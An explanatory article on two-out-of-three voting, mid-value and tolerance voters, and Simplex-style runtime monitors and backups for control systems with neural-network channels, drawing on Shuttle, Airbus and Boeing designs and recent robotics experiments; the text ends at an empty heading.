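# Two-out-of-three voting and comparison logic for neural-network control

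## Redundant channels, neural-network controllers and the purpose of a vote

Two-out-of-three voting lets a machine keep working when one of its three control computers fails. The computers work on the same task simultaneously, and the output on which any two agree goes to the actuators, the motors and hydraulic rams that move the machine. Engineers write this as 2-out-of-3, or 2oo3. Aircraft, spacecraft, railway signalling and nuclear plants use this arrangement or similar ones, and nearly all of the experience comes from computers that execute a written control law. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from training on data. Including one among the three computers changes what can go wrong, and therefore how much protection the vote gives.

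An aircraft might have three computers that control its elevator, the hinged surface at the tail that pitches the nose up or down. Each computer reads the pilot's stick, the airspeed and the pitch rate, and calculates an elevator angle many times a second. At some moment, computer A calculates 2.0 degrees, B calculates 2.1 and C calculates 14. A *channel* is a complete path from input to calculated output that could do the job alone. The *voter* turns the three outputs into one command. It can be software, a circuit or, as on the Space Shuttle, the actuator itself. In this example, any sensible voter would pass on about 2 degrees and reject C's output.

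### What can be wrong with a channel

C's 14 degrees could come from a burnt-out part or from a bit that radiation has flipped in memory. Engineers call such physical failures, which occur at unpredictable times, *random faults*. The number could also come from a mistake in C's program, such as a wrong sign that matters only at low speed with the flaps extended. That would be a *systematic fault*, an error in specification, design, code or training that recurs whenever the same conditions recur. In *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, Hitt and Mulcare (2001) treat design faults as the harder problem because engineers can often predict how a component will fail and what errors will follow, whereas a design fault shows up in ways that nobody anticipated.

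Voting handles random faults well because a burnt-out part in C does not make a burnt-out part in A more likely. This condition is called *independence*, and systematic faults can destroy it. If all three computers run the same program, the wrong sign makes them all propose 14 degrees at once, and the voter detects no disagreement. The failure of two or more channels from one shared cause is a *common-cause failure*, often called a "common-mode" failure in the avionics literature. The cause can also be physical, such as lightning or an overheated equipment bay. Hitt and Mulcare described common-mode failures as the dominant threat to safety-critical systems, ahead of physical hardware faults. The usual countermeasure is *diversity*, a deliberate difference between channels in method, data, team, software or hardware, which makes a joint error less likely but does not rule it out.

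Systems also differ in what they must do after a fault. A railway signal can turn red to stop the trains, so a signalling computer may be *fail-safe*, meaning that it goes to a safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its main controls must be *fail-operational*, meaning that they keep working. According to Hitt and Mulcare, automatic landing on a civil aircraft typically has to survive any single failure. Fly-by-wire control, in which electrical signals replace the cables between the pilot and the control surfaces, typically has to survive two. The Shuttle's requirement was "fail operational/fail operational/fail safe". Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains that the first and second failures should leave the system completely operational, and the third should not cause a crash.

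### Why two channels are too few

Suppose the aircraft carries only A and C, and one proposes 2 degrees while the other proposes 14. The 12-degree gap proves that something is wrong, but not which value is wrong. A pair can therefore switch itself off safely, but it cannot keep operating on comparison alone.

In *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (IBM, 1976), Sklaroff explains that once failures had left only two computers, comparison could still detect a disagreement but could not identify the failed machine. Each computer then had to test itself, and self-tests can miss failures. Sklaroff measures them by coverage, the probability of detecting a failure given that one has occurred. Built-in circuitry covered 36.9 percent of the central processor's critical hardware. Adding a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm when the program stops cycling, raised coverage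 to 68.5 percent, and a short microcode test raised it to 88.7 percent. A longer test program reached 96.8 percent but needed too much storage and processing time to run in flight.

A rough calculation shows why coverage matters. If each of two computers has a small probability *p* of failing during the rest of the flight, the chance that one of them fails is about 2*p*. With coverage *c*, the system fails to remove the faulty machine with probability 1 − *c*, so the chance of losing control is about 2*p*(1 − *c*). At *c* = 0.5 this equals *p*, the same as for a single computer. Sklaroff's fuller derivation gives the same 50 percent threshold, below which adding a second computer makes losing control more likely.

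With B back in the comparison, the voter can drop C without any self-test, because A and B are 0.1 degree apart and C is about 12 degrees from both. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) states that any interface on the 777 that had to keep working after a first failure needed at least three inputs. For example, the flight computers take the middle of three radio-altimeter readings. If one altimeter has failed and the remaining two disagree by more than a preset amount, the computers discard both.

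Comparing three channels shows only which one differs from the other two. Treating that channel as wrong assumes that two channels will not make the same mistake at the same moment. The standard formula for the reliability of a 2oo3 vote relies on a similar assumption.

### Two conventions for "M-out-of-N"

The label "M-out-of-N" has two meanings in the engineering literature, so the same hardware can have different names. In trip systems, which shut down a reactor or a chemical plant when a measurement leaves its permitted range, M is the number of channels, out of N, that must vote for the safe action to trigger it. A 1oo2 trip system shuts the plant down when either channel calls for it, and a 2oo2 system only when both do. In some railway papers, M is instead the number of consistent results the system needs before it accepts an output. Without them, it goes to its safe state.

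If a railway signal turns green only when two computers both propose green, the pair is a 2oo2 system under the railway convention, because the output needs two consistent results. Under the trip convention, which counts the votes for red, the same pair is 1oo2, because one computer is enough to hold the signal at red. Both computers would have to be wrong to send a train into an occupied section of track, but a reader who mixed up the conventions would conclude that one faulty computer could do it.

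If outputs have only two values and M of N channels must agree before the system permits an action, then N − M + 1 refusals are enough to prevent it, because they leave fewer than M approvals. For three channels with M = 2, this gives 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so the arrangement is called 2oo3 whether the name counts the channels needed to permit the action or those needed to prevent it.

| Rule for a green signal | Name by results accepted | Name by votes for the safe action | One channel wrongly proposes green | One channel wrongly proposes red |
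|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two propose green | 2oo2 | 1oo2 | Signal stays red | Trains stop needlessly |
| Either of two proposes green | 1oo2 | 2oo2 | Signal turns green, dangerously | Signal still turns green |
| Any two of three propose green | 2oo3 | 2oo3 | Signal stays red | Signal still turns green |

An elevator angle fits neither convention neatly. No single angle is safe in all conditions, so the system has no default to trip to. Three angles can also all differ, whereas at least two of three red-or-green proposals always match, so the designer has to decide how close two angles must be to count as agreeing. Hitt and Mulcare record that some systems require the outputs of healthy channels to match bit for bit, while others accept any outputs within a threshold of each other.

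### What changes when a channel is a neural network

In a *conventional channel*, engineers write the control law themselves. A simple law sets the elevator angle to a constant times the difference between the demanded and measured pitch rates, plus a second constant times the accumulated difference. A reviewer can ask why each term is there. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how Airbus engineers specify flight-control functions in a graphical language in which every symbol has a formal definition, and how software tools translate a significant part of that specification into code.

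A *neural channel* can read the same inputs and propose the same kind of output, but a trained network does the calculation. In a small network with one hidden layer, the inputs form a list of numbers *x*, and the calculation has two steps:

*h* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

angle = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

Here σ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The tables of numbers *W* and *b* hold the weights, and there can be hundreds to millions of them. A training program sets the weights automatically, adjusting them step by step until the network imitates a good controller on recorded examples or scores well in simulated flights. The designers choose the examples, the score and the shape of the network. No individual weight corresponds to a requirement that a reviewer could check.

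Engineers accept this loss because networks can do things that are hard to write down. They can take camera images as input, fit aerodynamic behaviour that no compact equation describes, and approximate, in a short and fixed time, the result of an optimisation that would be too slow to run on board.

The errors of a neural-network channel are mostly systematic. Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, the same inputs always give the same angle. If the training data held few examples of flight with ice on the wings, the proposed angle may be wrong in that condition. The error would then recur on every aircraft that carries the network whenever the condition returns, and three copies would agree on the wrong angle. Random faults still matter because a flipped bit can corrupt a stored weight as easily as a program instruction, but a vote among three copies handles these faults in the usual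 way. A systematic error may not be foreseeable, since the inputs that trigger it may lie in a small region between those the developers tested, and the failure then appears random in service. Networks that keep learning in flight are even harder to deal with because their response to the same input changes over time.

### The Shuttle, the A320 and the 777

Three well-documented vehicles show how designers dealt with random and systematic faults before neural networks were a candidate. All of their channels were conventional.

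The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers. Sklaroff reports that during ascent, re-entry and landing, four of them received the same data, ran the same program and sent commands to the actuators over separate lines. Each control surface's actuator summed the forces of four servo mechanisms and bypassed any servo whose pressure differed from the others for too long. A wrong command could therefore continue for many cycles without disturbing the flight. Each computer also compared a checksum of its commands with those of the other computers. After two mismatches in a row, it voted against the computer that disagreed. If two computers voted against the same one, a failure signal appeared on the crew's panel.

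This protected the crew against broken hardware, but an error in the common program would have affected all four computers at once. The original design had no backup for this case, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, a 1989 history by John Hanaway and Robert Moorehead. Concern about such an error, and about the complexity of keeping four computers tightly synchronized, led NASA to load the fifth computer with separately developed software. Testing could not have ruled out an error in the common program. In a NASA paper printed together with Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, Humphrey and Price reported that the primary flight software had more than 400,000 computer words and estimated that testing every combination of branches would take over 10,000 years of computer time. The fifth computer did not vote with the other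 four, and the crew would have switched to it by hand.

The primary and backup systems could share mistakes even though their software was separate. To save money, the backup team reused applicable data from the primary system's testing. In one test case, Chevers writes, the primary and backup results matched very closely and both were wrong. The error would have had no major effect on the flight, but the team then checked more cases and did some independent analysis.

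The Airbus A320, certified in 1988, does not use majority voting among its flight-control computers. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes five computers, each with a command half and a monitoring half that run different software. When the two halves differ by more than a threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and the next one in a fixed order of priority takes over. Each computer is therefore a pair of the kind used in railways, in which both halves must agree for a result to be accepted (2oo2), but either can stop the computer (1oo2). This pairing makes each computer fail-safe, and the spare computers keep the aircraft flying, if necessary with only one of the five.

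Airbus also built in diversity. The five computers are of two types, from different design teams and with different microprocessors, and they contain four software packages, although one would have been enough to do the work. Traverse and colleagues report that this diversity helped in service. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both computers of one type shut down because their batch contained a component that did not meet the specified temperature range. A third computer from the same batch would probably have shut down too, but the computers of the other type, which had different hardware, remained available.

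Boeing chose voting for the 777's three primary flight computers. Bartley explains that each computer compares its own command for an actuator with the commands from the other two and sends out the middle value. If the three commands were 2.0, 2.1 and 14 degrees, all three computers would send 2.1. Each computer also contains three computing "lanes", any two of which can declare the third failed. Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, while FlightGlobal, a trade publication, describes three different sets of microprocessors in each computer, all performing identical calculations. The accounts are consistent if Bartley meant that the calculations are identical, not the chips. According to Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, Boeing also provided electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths in triplicate. Because of this redundancy, an airline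 may fly passengers for a day with one flight computer out of service.

Regulators rely on redundancy and also on *assurance levels*, which grade how rigorously a manufacturer has to develop each function. Aviation uses levels E to A, with A the strictest, and many industrial and railway standards use safety integrity levels 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Traverse and colleagues write that Airbus applied level A to its flight controls, where the rules allow a catastrophic combination of failures a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They found no clear requirement in those rules that a design tolerate its own design faults, except where the manufacturer wants to reduce its development assurance effort.

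## Which channels are neural networks, and which can outvote which

A 2-out-of-3 voter compares the channels' outputs regardless of how each channel produced them. Two neural channels that agree on a wrong elevator angle outvote a conventional channel that has the right one, and two conventional channels that agree outvote a neural channel even when its angle is better. Which channels are neural therefore determines how much harm a network can do and how useful it can be. For three-channel layouts, most of these consequences follow from the voting rule itself. Tests on robots and in simulation exist for a different layout, in which a monitor checks a single neural controller and switches to a conventional backup when necessary.

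### Three neural channels

If all three channels run copies of the same trained network, the vote protects only against random faults. The network's mistakes reach the actuators in full, along with any improvements it makes over a conventional control law.

A designer can instead train three different networks, for instance on separate data. The voter then rejects a mistake that only one network makes, but still accepts one that two networks share. Unlike copies, different networks can also disagree when all three are working correctly. Several elevator angles may be acceptable at a given moment, so the networks might propose 1, 3 and 5 degrees. If the voter requires two angles within 1 degree of each other, it finds no majority.

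After one channel fails, comparing the remaining two can reveal a disagreement but not which channel is wrong, and the aircraft has no other kind of controller to switch to. If the two networks disagree because the aircraft has entered a condition missing from their training data, both may be wrong.

### Two channels of one kind and one of the other

If the voter passes on the middle of the three channels' angles, as on the Boeing 777, its output always stays within the range between any two of them. Two channels of the same kind therefore limit the output, and the third can only affect where it falls within those limits. If two conventional channels compute 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, the output stays between those values whatever the network computes. Likewise, if two networks compute 6.9 and 7.0 degrees, the conventional channel cannot move the output outside that range.

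The table gives a made-up example. The network handles gusts better than the conventional law, but its training data contained no flights with ice on the wings. Channels of the same kind propose identical angles.

| Condition | Best angle | Conventional law proposes | Network proposes | Output with one neural channel | Output with two neural channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° |
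| Gusts | 4° | 2° | 4° | 2° | 4° |
| Ice | 2° | 2° | 7° | 2° | 7° |

With one neural channel, the aircraft is safe in ice but gains nothing in gusts. The network can improve on the conventional law only when its output differs, and the two conventional channels then outvote it. With two neural channels, the aircraft responds better in gusts, but in ice the networks outvote a conventional channel that is correct. If the system disconnects any channel that differs from the others for too long, it will disconnect the conventional one, and the harm can continue after the aircraft leaves the ice.

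Relaxing the definition of agreement does not remove the dilemma. A designer with one neural channel could have the voter accept the network's angle whenever it is within 2 degrees of the conventional one. The aircraft would then get the full 4 degrees in gusts, and the voter would reject the network's 7 degrees in ice. But the voter would also accept a wrong angle of 4 degrees in calm air, because the tolerance sets the same limit on helpful and harmful departures from the conventional angle.

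A single neural channel is still somewhat useful as a spare. If one conventional channel fails and outputs 14 degrees while the other outputs 2 and the network 3, the middle value is 3, which is close to right. But once the system has removed the failed channel, one neural and one conventional channel remain, and the designer needs a rule for when they differ. If the conventional channel takes precedence, the network again adds nothing, but if the network takes precedence, its errors go unchecked. The same question arises when a system with two neural channels and one conventional channel loses a network. If it loses the conventional channel instead, the aircraft depends on two networks.

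### Taking the safer of two answers

Two channels can be enough for functions where one answer is safer than the other. Suppose a driverless train carries a neural and a conventional obstacle detector and brakes if either reports an obstacle. In the trip convention, this is 1oo2. If each detector misses one obstacle in a hundred, and the misses are independent, both miss only one obstacle in ten thousand. But false alarms add up, so if each detector stops the train needlessly once a month, the train makes about two needless stops a month.

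In this layout, the network can make the train more cautious but never less. It can detect an obstacle that the conventional detector misses, but it cannot cancel the conventional detector's false alarms, even if avoiding false alarms is its main strength. If one detector gets stuck on "obstacle", the train stops, but if it gets stuck on "clear", the train relies on the other detector alone, possibly without anyone noticing.

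The rule does not apply to an elevator, which has no safe default angle. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that even in airborne collision avoidance, an unnecessary corrective action may itself be a hazard or may add to the pilot's workload.

### A monitor and a backup

None of the three-way mixes keeps the network's advantage while containing its errors. A designer can avoid this trade-off by testing the network's output for something other than agreement with the other channels. Fenn and colleagues examine several such layouts, which aviation engineers developed for conventional software, and consider how they work when the complicated function inside them is a neural network.

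In the active-monitor pattern, a second component checks the network and disconnects its output, or marks it invalid, when it finds a fault. Nothing takes the network's place, so the pattern suits functions whose loss matters less than their malfunction. In the backup pattern, a second controller takes over when the first one fails, but the first has to detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert the backup. Complete loss of output is fairly easy to detect. A wrong angle is harder to detect because the network still delivers it on time and in the right format, and Fenn and colleagues think networks have limited ability to detect their own errors.

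They therefore consider a combination in which a monitor decides when the backup takes over, which is a form of runtime assurance. The monitor receives trusted inputs, and engineers develop the monitor, the switch and the backup to a higher standard than the network. Fenn and colleagues cite Auto GCAS, an automatic system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, as evidence that this works in aviation.

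The network and the backup can disagree without consequence. As long as the monitor finds nothing wrong, the network controls the machine alone and keeps its full advantage. Once the monitor intervenes, the backup controls the machine alone, perhaps with no more than what Fenn and colleagues call a "limp home" capability. A fault in the backup may stay hidden until the machine needs the backup. If the monitor approves everything, the network is effectively the only channel, so the safety of the arrangement depends on what the monitor checks.

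### Why it is hard to specify a monitor for a network

A monitor that checks only the network's inputs needs to describe which inputs lead to bad outputs. For a simple control law, engineers can often do this by setting a permitted range for each input. But a network may fail in a small region well inside those ranges, and Fenn and colleagues warn that range checks may not be enough. A monitor that checks only the outputs needs a definition of a safe output that applies in every situation, which is difficult because seven degrees of elevator can be right at one moment and wrong at another. Checking both gives the monitor more information but makes it more complex and harder to verify.

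A separate sensor could instead check whether conditions are suitable for the network. If engineers trained a camera-based network in good visibility, the monitor could use a light sensor to switch the network off at dusk. This requires engineers to know in advance which conditions degrade the network. Fenn and colleagues also report an objection from Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who argued in 2020 that the main system's perception will surely be better equipped than that of the monitor judging it.

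Researchers have also built detectors for inputs that differ from the training data. Many of these detectors are built with machine learning, so an engineer who cannot show that the network is reliable has the same difficulty with the detector. Inputs that resemble the training data but still produce a wrong answer are even harder to detect. Fenn and colleagues call them surprises because nobody knew about them beforehand, so nobody could specify a check for them.

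Most networks receive inputs that ordinary software has already scaled and filtered. If the monitor uses the same processed inputs, an error in that software can make both wrong at once. The engineers must therefore either develop the filtering software as rigorously as the monitor or give the monitor the raw data. Switching to the backup can also make the command jump, for example if the network's output was 4 degrees and the backup's is 2. Fenn and colleagues note that the switching behaviour can itself be a safety property.

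Two other patterns in their paper correct the network's output without replacing the network. In the first, which Groß and colleagues proposed for cars in 2022, the network supplies an estimate, such as the grip of the tyres on the road, and a measure of its uncertainty. When the uncertainty is too high, the system substitutes a worst-case value. This fails if the network is wrong but reports low uncertainty, as can happen with unfamiliar inputs. The second, from Schuster and colleagues, enlarges the boxes that a network draws around objects in an image by a factor that guarantees each box contains the whole object. The guarantee does not cover objects the network missed, since they have no box to enlarge.

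### Switching while the backup can still recover

The Simplex architecture avoids much of this difficulty because its monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the machine back to safety if it took over now, not whether the network's command is a good one. The result of this check depends on the machine and the backup, both of which engineers can analyse, and hardly at all on the network.

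Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built such a system for a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. Four numbers describe its state: the angles of the pendulum and of the arm that carries it, and the speeds at which both are changing. The states from which the backup can restore balance form its *region of attraction*. Nobody can calculate this region exactly, so the researchers fitted a four-dimensional ellipsoid inside it. With the state written as a list *x* measured from the upright position, and a table of numbers *P* that fixes the shape of the ellipsoid, the monitor calculates

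*s* = *x*ᵀ*P**x*

The value of *s* is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the surface of the ellipsoid. The network stays in control while *s* is below 1. When *s* reaches 1, a simple conventional controller takes over and keeps control until *s* falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

The network was small, with 769 adjustable parameters, and it learned in simulation. When the researchers pushed the real pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor then switched to the conventional controller, which restored the balance, and the network resumed control. A new command was due every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds. If the network's command is late, the monitor also switches to the conventional controller instead of using stale data.

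The weakness is that a single bad command between checks could carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the backup cannot recover. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor would have to predict the next state to guarantee that this cannot happen. They left the prediction out because of the time limit, because the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate, and because the problem never occurred in their tests. They also note that a pendulum does not need a neural controller, so the experiment tests the switch and gives no evidence that the network performed better than the conventional law.

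Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, included the prediction and found that its length mattered a great deal. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. It had two conventional backup controllers, a slower one that could recover from a wider range of states and a faster one that could recover from a narrower range. Every 0.05 seconds, a decision module predicted where the untrusted controller's command would lead and allowed it only if at least one backup could recover from there.

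In an idealised simulation, predicting one step ahead was enough. The researchers reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. Two backups also let the untrusted controller keep control a little longer. The average deviation when control switched was 0.44 metres, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 for each backup alone. On the real robot, which had wheel slip and delays that the model left out, one-step prediction failed badly. The table gives the largest deviation, in metres, across circular paths of three curvatures.

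| Prediction length | Slower backup only | Faster backup only | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

At 0.5 seconds, either backup alone kept the robot within the limit, but the two together did not. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to switching directly to the faster backup during a recovery. The second conventional backup therefore gave the untrusted controller slightly more freedom but introduced a new way to fail. The safe prediction length came from experiment rather than the mathematical analysis, so the formal guarantee covers the simplified model but not the robot.

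In all of these trials the untrusted controller was conventional, with faults added on purpose. Only three runs, on an urban track, used a neural network, which had learned to imitate a human driver. The prediction length was 0.6 seconds. Excluding the start and end of the track, the backups intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The network therefore did nearly all of the driving, a benefit that a vote with two conventional channels would have removed. Three runs are too few to show how often the arrangement fails.

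### Slowing down, stopping and staying on the backup

When a machine can safely slow down or stop, the backup can be much simpler. Nesti and colleagues also tested a small rover that a neural controller drove along a corridor. A laser scanner measured the distance to the nearest surfaces. As the distance shrank, the safe controller limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. This resembles taking the safer of two answers, because the rover always uses the lower of the neural controller's speed and the limit.

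When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe controller triggered a stop within the scanner's 0.1-second cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more and entered the slower zones, but finished the roughly 20-metre course without a collision or a safety stop. The network and the safe controller used the same laser distances, so if the scanner overstated the distance to a wall, both could have acted on the wrong distance. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults, which they did not build.

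Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, used a more capable backup on a heavy off-road robot (they give its mass as both 4,836 and 6,000 kilograms). The network controls the wheel speeds precisely in normal conditions. If a disturbance pushes the tracking error past a set threshold, a first safety layer switches the network off and starts an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself to disturbances without a model of the machine. A second layer shuts the robot down if the disturbance becomes too severe for either controller.

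The network does not regain control for the rest of the operation. This prevents rapid switching between the two controllers, but it also means that one severe disturbance leaves the robot without the network's precision until the work is finished. Shahna and Mattila's system switches when performance has already become poor, whereas a Simplex monitor switches while the backup can still recover. If the first layer acts too late, the second stops the robot. An aircraft could use only the first layer, because it cannot stop in flight.

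### Letting the safety layer use the network's output

A conventional safety layer can be so cautious that it rarely lets the network do its job. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a self-driving car. It starts from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional algorithm checks laser-scanner data for obstacles that the neural driving system has missed. The algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle whose height *y* at distance *x* satisfies *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The designers use this guarantee to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the algorithm has no information about lanes, so the car also brakes for harmless objects beside its path.

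Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the lane boundaries the neural system finds. An obstacle in the car's own lane still triggers braking. For an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the car only releases the throttle, and it ignores anything farther away. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, running each system ten times in each scenario. They made the neural system behave as if the obstacle were absent.

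| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane. With an obstacle in their own lane, the cars with a safety layer stopped and did not finish the route. The design also lets the safety layer alert the neural planner to the missed obstacle, so that the planner can plan a new path before any braking. The driving network in the first simulator could not accept such alerts. In a different simulator, with a planner that could, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

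The safety proof for this design requires the lane detector to be independent of the obstacle detector, which Bansal and colleagues define as neither feeding its output to the other. They rule out using any network output that the obstacle detector itself depends on, because one error could then affect both layers. Their definition still allows the two detectors to share a cause of failure, such as the same camera images or training data, so it is weaker than the statistical independence that a vote relies on.

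The distinction matters when both detectors fail at once. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error leads directly to a dangerous plan, *f*₂ the probability that an uncorrected obstacle error does, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues derive these probabilities of a dangerous plan, given that both detectors have failed:

Perception Simplex: *f*₁

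Synergistic Simplex: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁)

Neural system alone: *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁)

They call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on *f*₃. If every lane error misled the safety layer, *f*₃ would be 1 and the car would be no safer than with the neural system alone. The neural system might miss a parked lorry and also draw the lane boundary on the wrong side of it. Perception Simplex would then brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues exclude such double failures from the guarantees of both designs. They also assume stationary obstacles, working sensors and, in their tests, correct lane detection, so the simulations do not measure how often a double failure would occur.

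### A stored table as a safety net

Monitoring is easiest when engineers already have the right answer for every input. Fenn and colleagues discuss such a case, a design by Damour and colleagues (2021) for ACAS-Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Conventional software can look up the advice in a large table, but neural networks can reproduce most of that table with much less memory and power. During development, engineers identify the regions where the networks perform poorly and keep the table entries for those regions as a safety net. In flight, the software takes its advice from the table if the current situation falls in one of those regions, and from the networks otherwise.

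Here the engineers settle every disagreement between the network and the conventional table in advance, in favour of the table, and use formal verification to show that the two are consistent elsewhere. The method requires a trusted table to compare with, and none exists for camera images of a runway. Because the network has to match the table, it cannot give better advice than the table, and its only advantage is that it uses less memory and power.

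The safety net adds no redundancy either. Only one source gives advice in any given situation, and if that source fails, the aircraft has no advice in the situations it covers. Fenn and colleagues therefore treat the design as a single channel and expect that critical functions would combine it with another pattern, such as runtime assurance or triple redundancy. One way would be to run the networks, the table and the selection logic on each of three computers and vote on the three results. The vote would handle hardware failures, and the table would handle the networks' known errors. The vote would not catch an error in the selection logic, because all three computers would have the same error.

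## How three outputs become one command

A neural channel and a conventional channel can disagree even when both work correctly, so the voter often has to produce one command from three different outputs. The voting rule determines how far a single bad channel can move the actuator.

In *A Novel Family of Weighted Average Voters for Fault-Tolerant Computer Control Systems*, Latif-Shabgahi, Hirst and Bennett divide voting rules into those that produce an output only if enough channels agree and those that always produce one, by selecting a single channel's output or blending several. In the algorithms below, *a*, *b* and *c* are the outputs of the three channels.

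### Exact majority

1. If *a* = *b*, output *a*.
2. If not, but *c* equals *a* or *b*, output *c*.
3. If all three differ, report that there is no majority.

This rule works for a red or green signal but is too strict for angles, because 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees would have no majority. Parhami notes in *New Designs for Voting Networks Based on the Boyer-Moore Majority-Finding Algorithm* that even identical processors can produce slightly different decimal results if the compiler or hardware changes the order of the instructions.

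Hardware designers sometimes simplify the rule by voting on each binary digit separately. If at least two channels output the same value, the vote returns that value. Otherwise, it may return a number that no channel output. For example, three channels might output 6, 5 and 3, which are 110, 101 and 011 in binary. Each position contains two ones and a zero, so the vote produces 111, or 7, which is larger than any of the three outputs.

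The Boyer-Moore algorithm, which Parhami adapts for hardware, never outputs a value that no channel produced. With three channels, it compares *a* with *b* and outputs *a* if they match and *c* otherwise. This single comparison finds the majority value if there is one. If there is no majority, the algorithm can still output *c*, simply because *c* comes last. Parhami therefore proposes checking for a majority in parallel while the result is already in use, and rerunning the calculation in the rare case that the check fails. Rerunning the calculation cannot undo the movement of an elevator, so a control voter would have to finish the check before sending the command or tolerate an occasional bad command for one cycle.

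### Majority within a tolerance

Allowing a small difference ε between agreeing channels makes majority voting usable for angles. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, use such a rule for sensor readings in a simulated airliner:

1. Calculate the three differences between pairs of channels.
2. If exactly one pair is within ε, output the midpoint of that pair.
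3. If all three pairs are within ε, output the mean of the three values.
4. If no pair is within ε, also output the mean.

With ε = 1 degree, the proposals 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 give 2.05. In the simulation, the autopilot had to reach a vertical speed of 2.5 metres per second and settle within 5 percent of it in ten seconds. With single sensors, moderate noise or a slow drift in the readings made it miss this requirement. With three sensors for each quantity and one of them faulty, it met this requirement and the three others that Bozzano and colleagues checked. The voter does not protect against two faulty sensors of the same kind. These votes were on measurements, which have one true value, whereas a command may have several acceptable values.

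When outputs agree if they are within a tolerance, *a* can agree with *b*, and *b* with *c*, while *a* and *c* disagree. Parhami gives the example of 2.010, 2.020 and 2.022 with a tolerance of 0.01. For the elevator, this would happen with outputs of 2.0, 2.9 and 3.7 degrees and a tolerance of 1 degree. The four steps above assign no output in this case because two pairs agree. A designer could choose the midpoint of either pair (2.45 or 3.3) or the middle value (2.9). Any of these may be acceptable, but the designer has to specify one in the software.

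The command can also jump when the difference between two channels crosses the tolerance. If the channels output 2.0, 2.9 and 9.0 degrees, the first two agree and the command is their mean, 2.45. If the second output rises to 3.1, no pair agrees and the command becomes the mean of all three, 4.7. A change of 0.2 degrees in one channel therefore moves the elevator by 2.25 degrees. A wider tolerance makes such jumps rarer but lets larger errors count as agreement. It also affects when a comparison monitor declares a fault.

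### The middle value

Mid-value selection needs no tolerance:

1. Sort the three outputs.
2. Output the second.

For 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0, this gives 2.1 degrees. As in the mixed layouts above, the result always lies between the outputs of any two channels, so if at most one channel is wrong, the result lies between two correct outputs. To prove this, call the two correct outputs *g*₁ and *g*₂, with *g*₁ ≤ *g*₂, and the remaining output *w*. There are three cases.

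- If *w* is less than *g*₁, the sorted order is *w*, *g*₁, *g*₂, and the median is *g*₁.
- If *w* lies between *g*₁ and *g*₂, the median is *w*, which is inside the range.
- If *w* is greater than *g*₂, the sorted order is *g*₁, *g*₂, *w*, and the median is *g*₂.

The output therefore stays within the range however extreme *w* is. If both correct channels are within half a degree of the ideal angle, the command is too. The proof holds however the third channel failed, whether a part burnt out or the network received an unfamiliar input.

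The median rule can fail when two channels are wrong in the same direction. With outputs of 2, 9 and 12 degrees, where only 2 is correct, the median is 9. If the errors are in opposite directions, as with −10, 2 and 9, the correct value is in the middle and is selected. Errors from a shared cause may well be in the same direction, as with the two networks in ice.

A median needs three channels. Hitt and Mulcare describe a voter for use when one channel has already failed, which takes the lower of the two remaining signals. This prevents a failed channel from driving the control surface to full deflection. However, the voter would always select a channel stuck at zero, so a lasting disagreement leaves the aircraft without the function those channels provide.

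### Averages and weights

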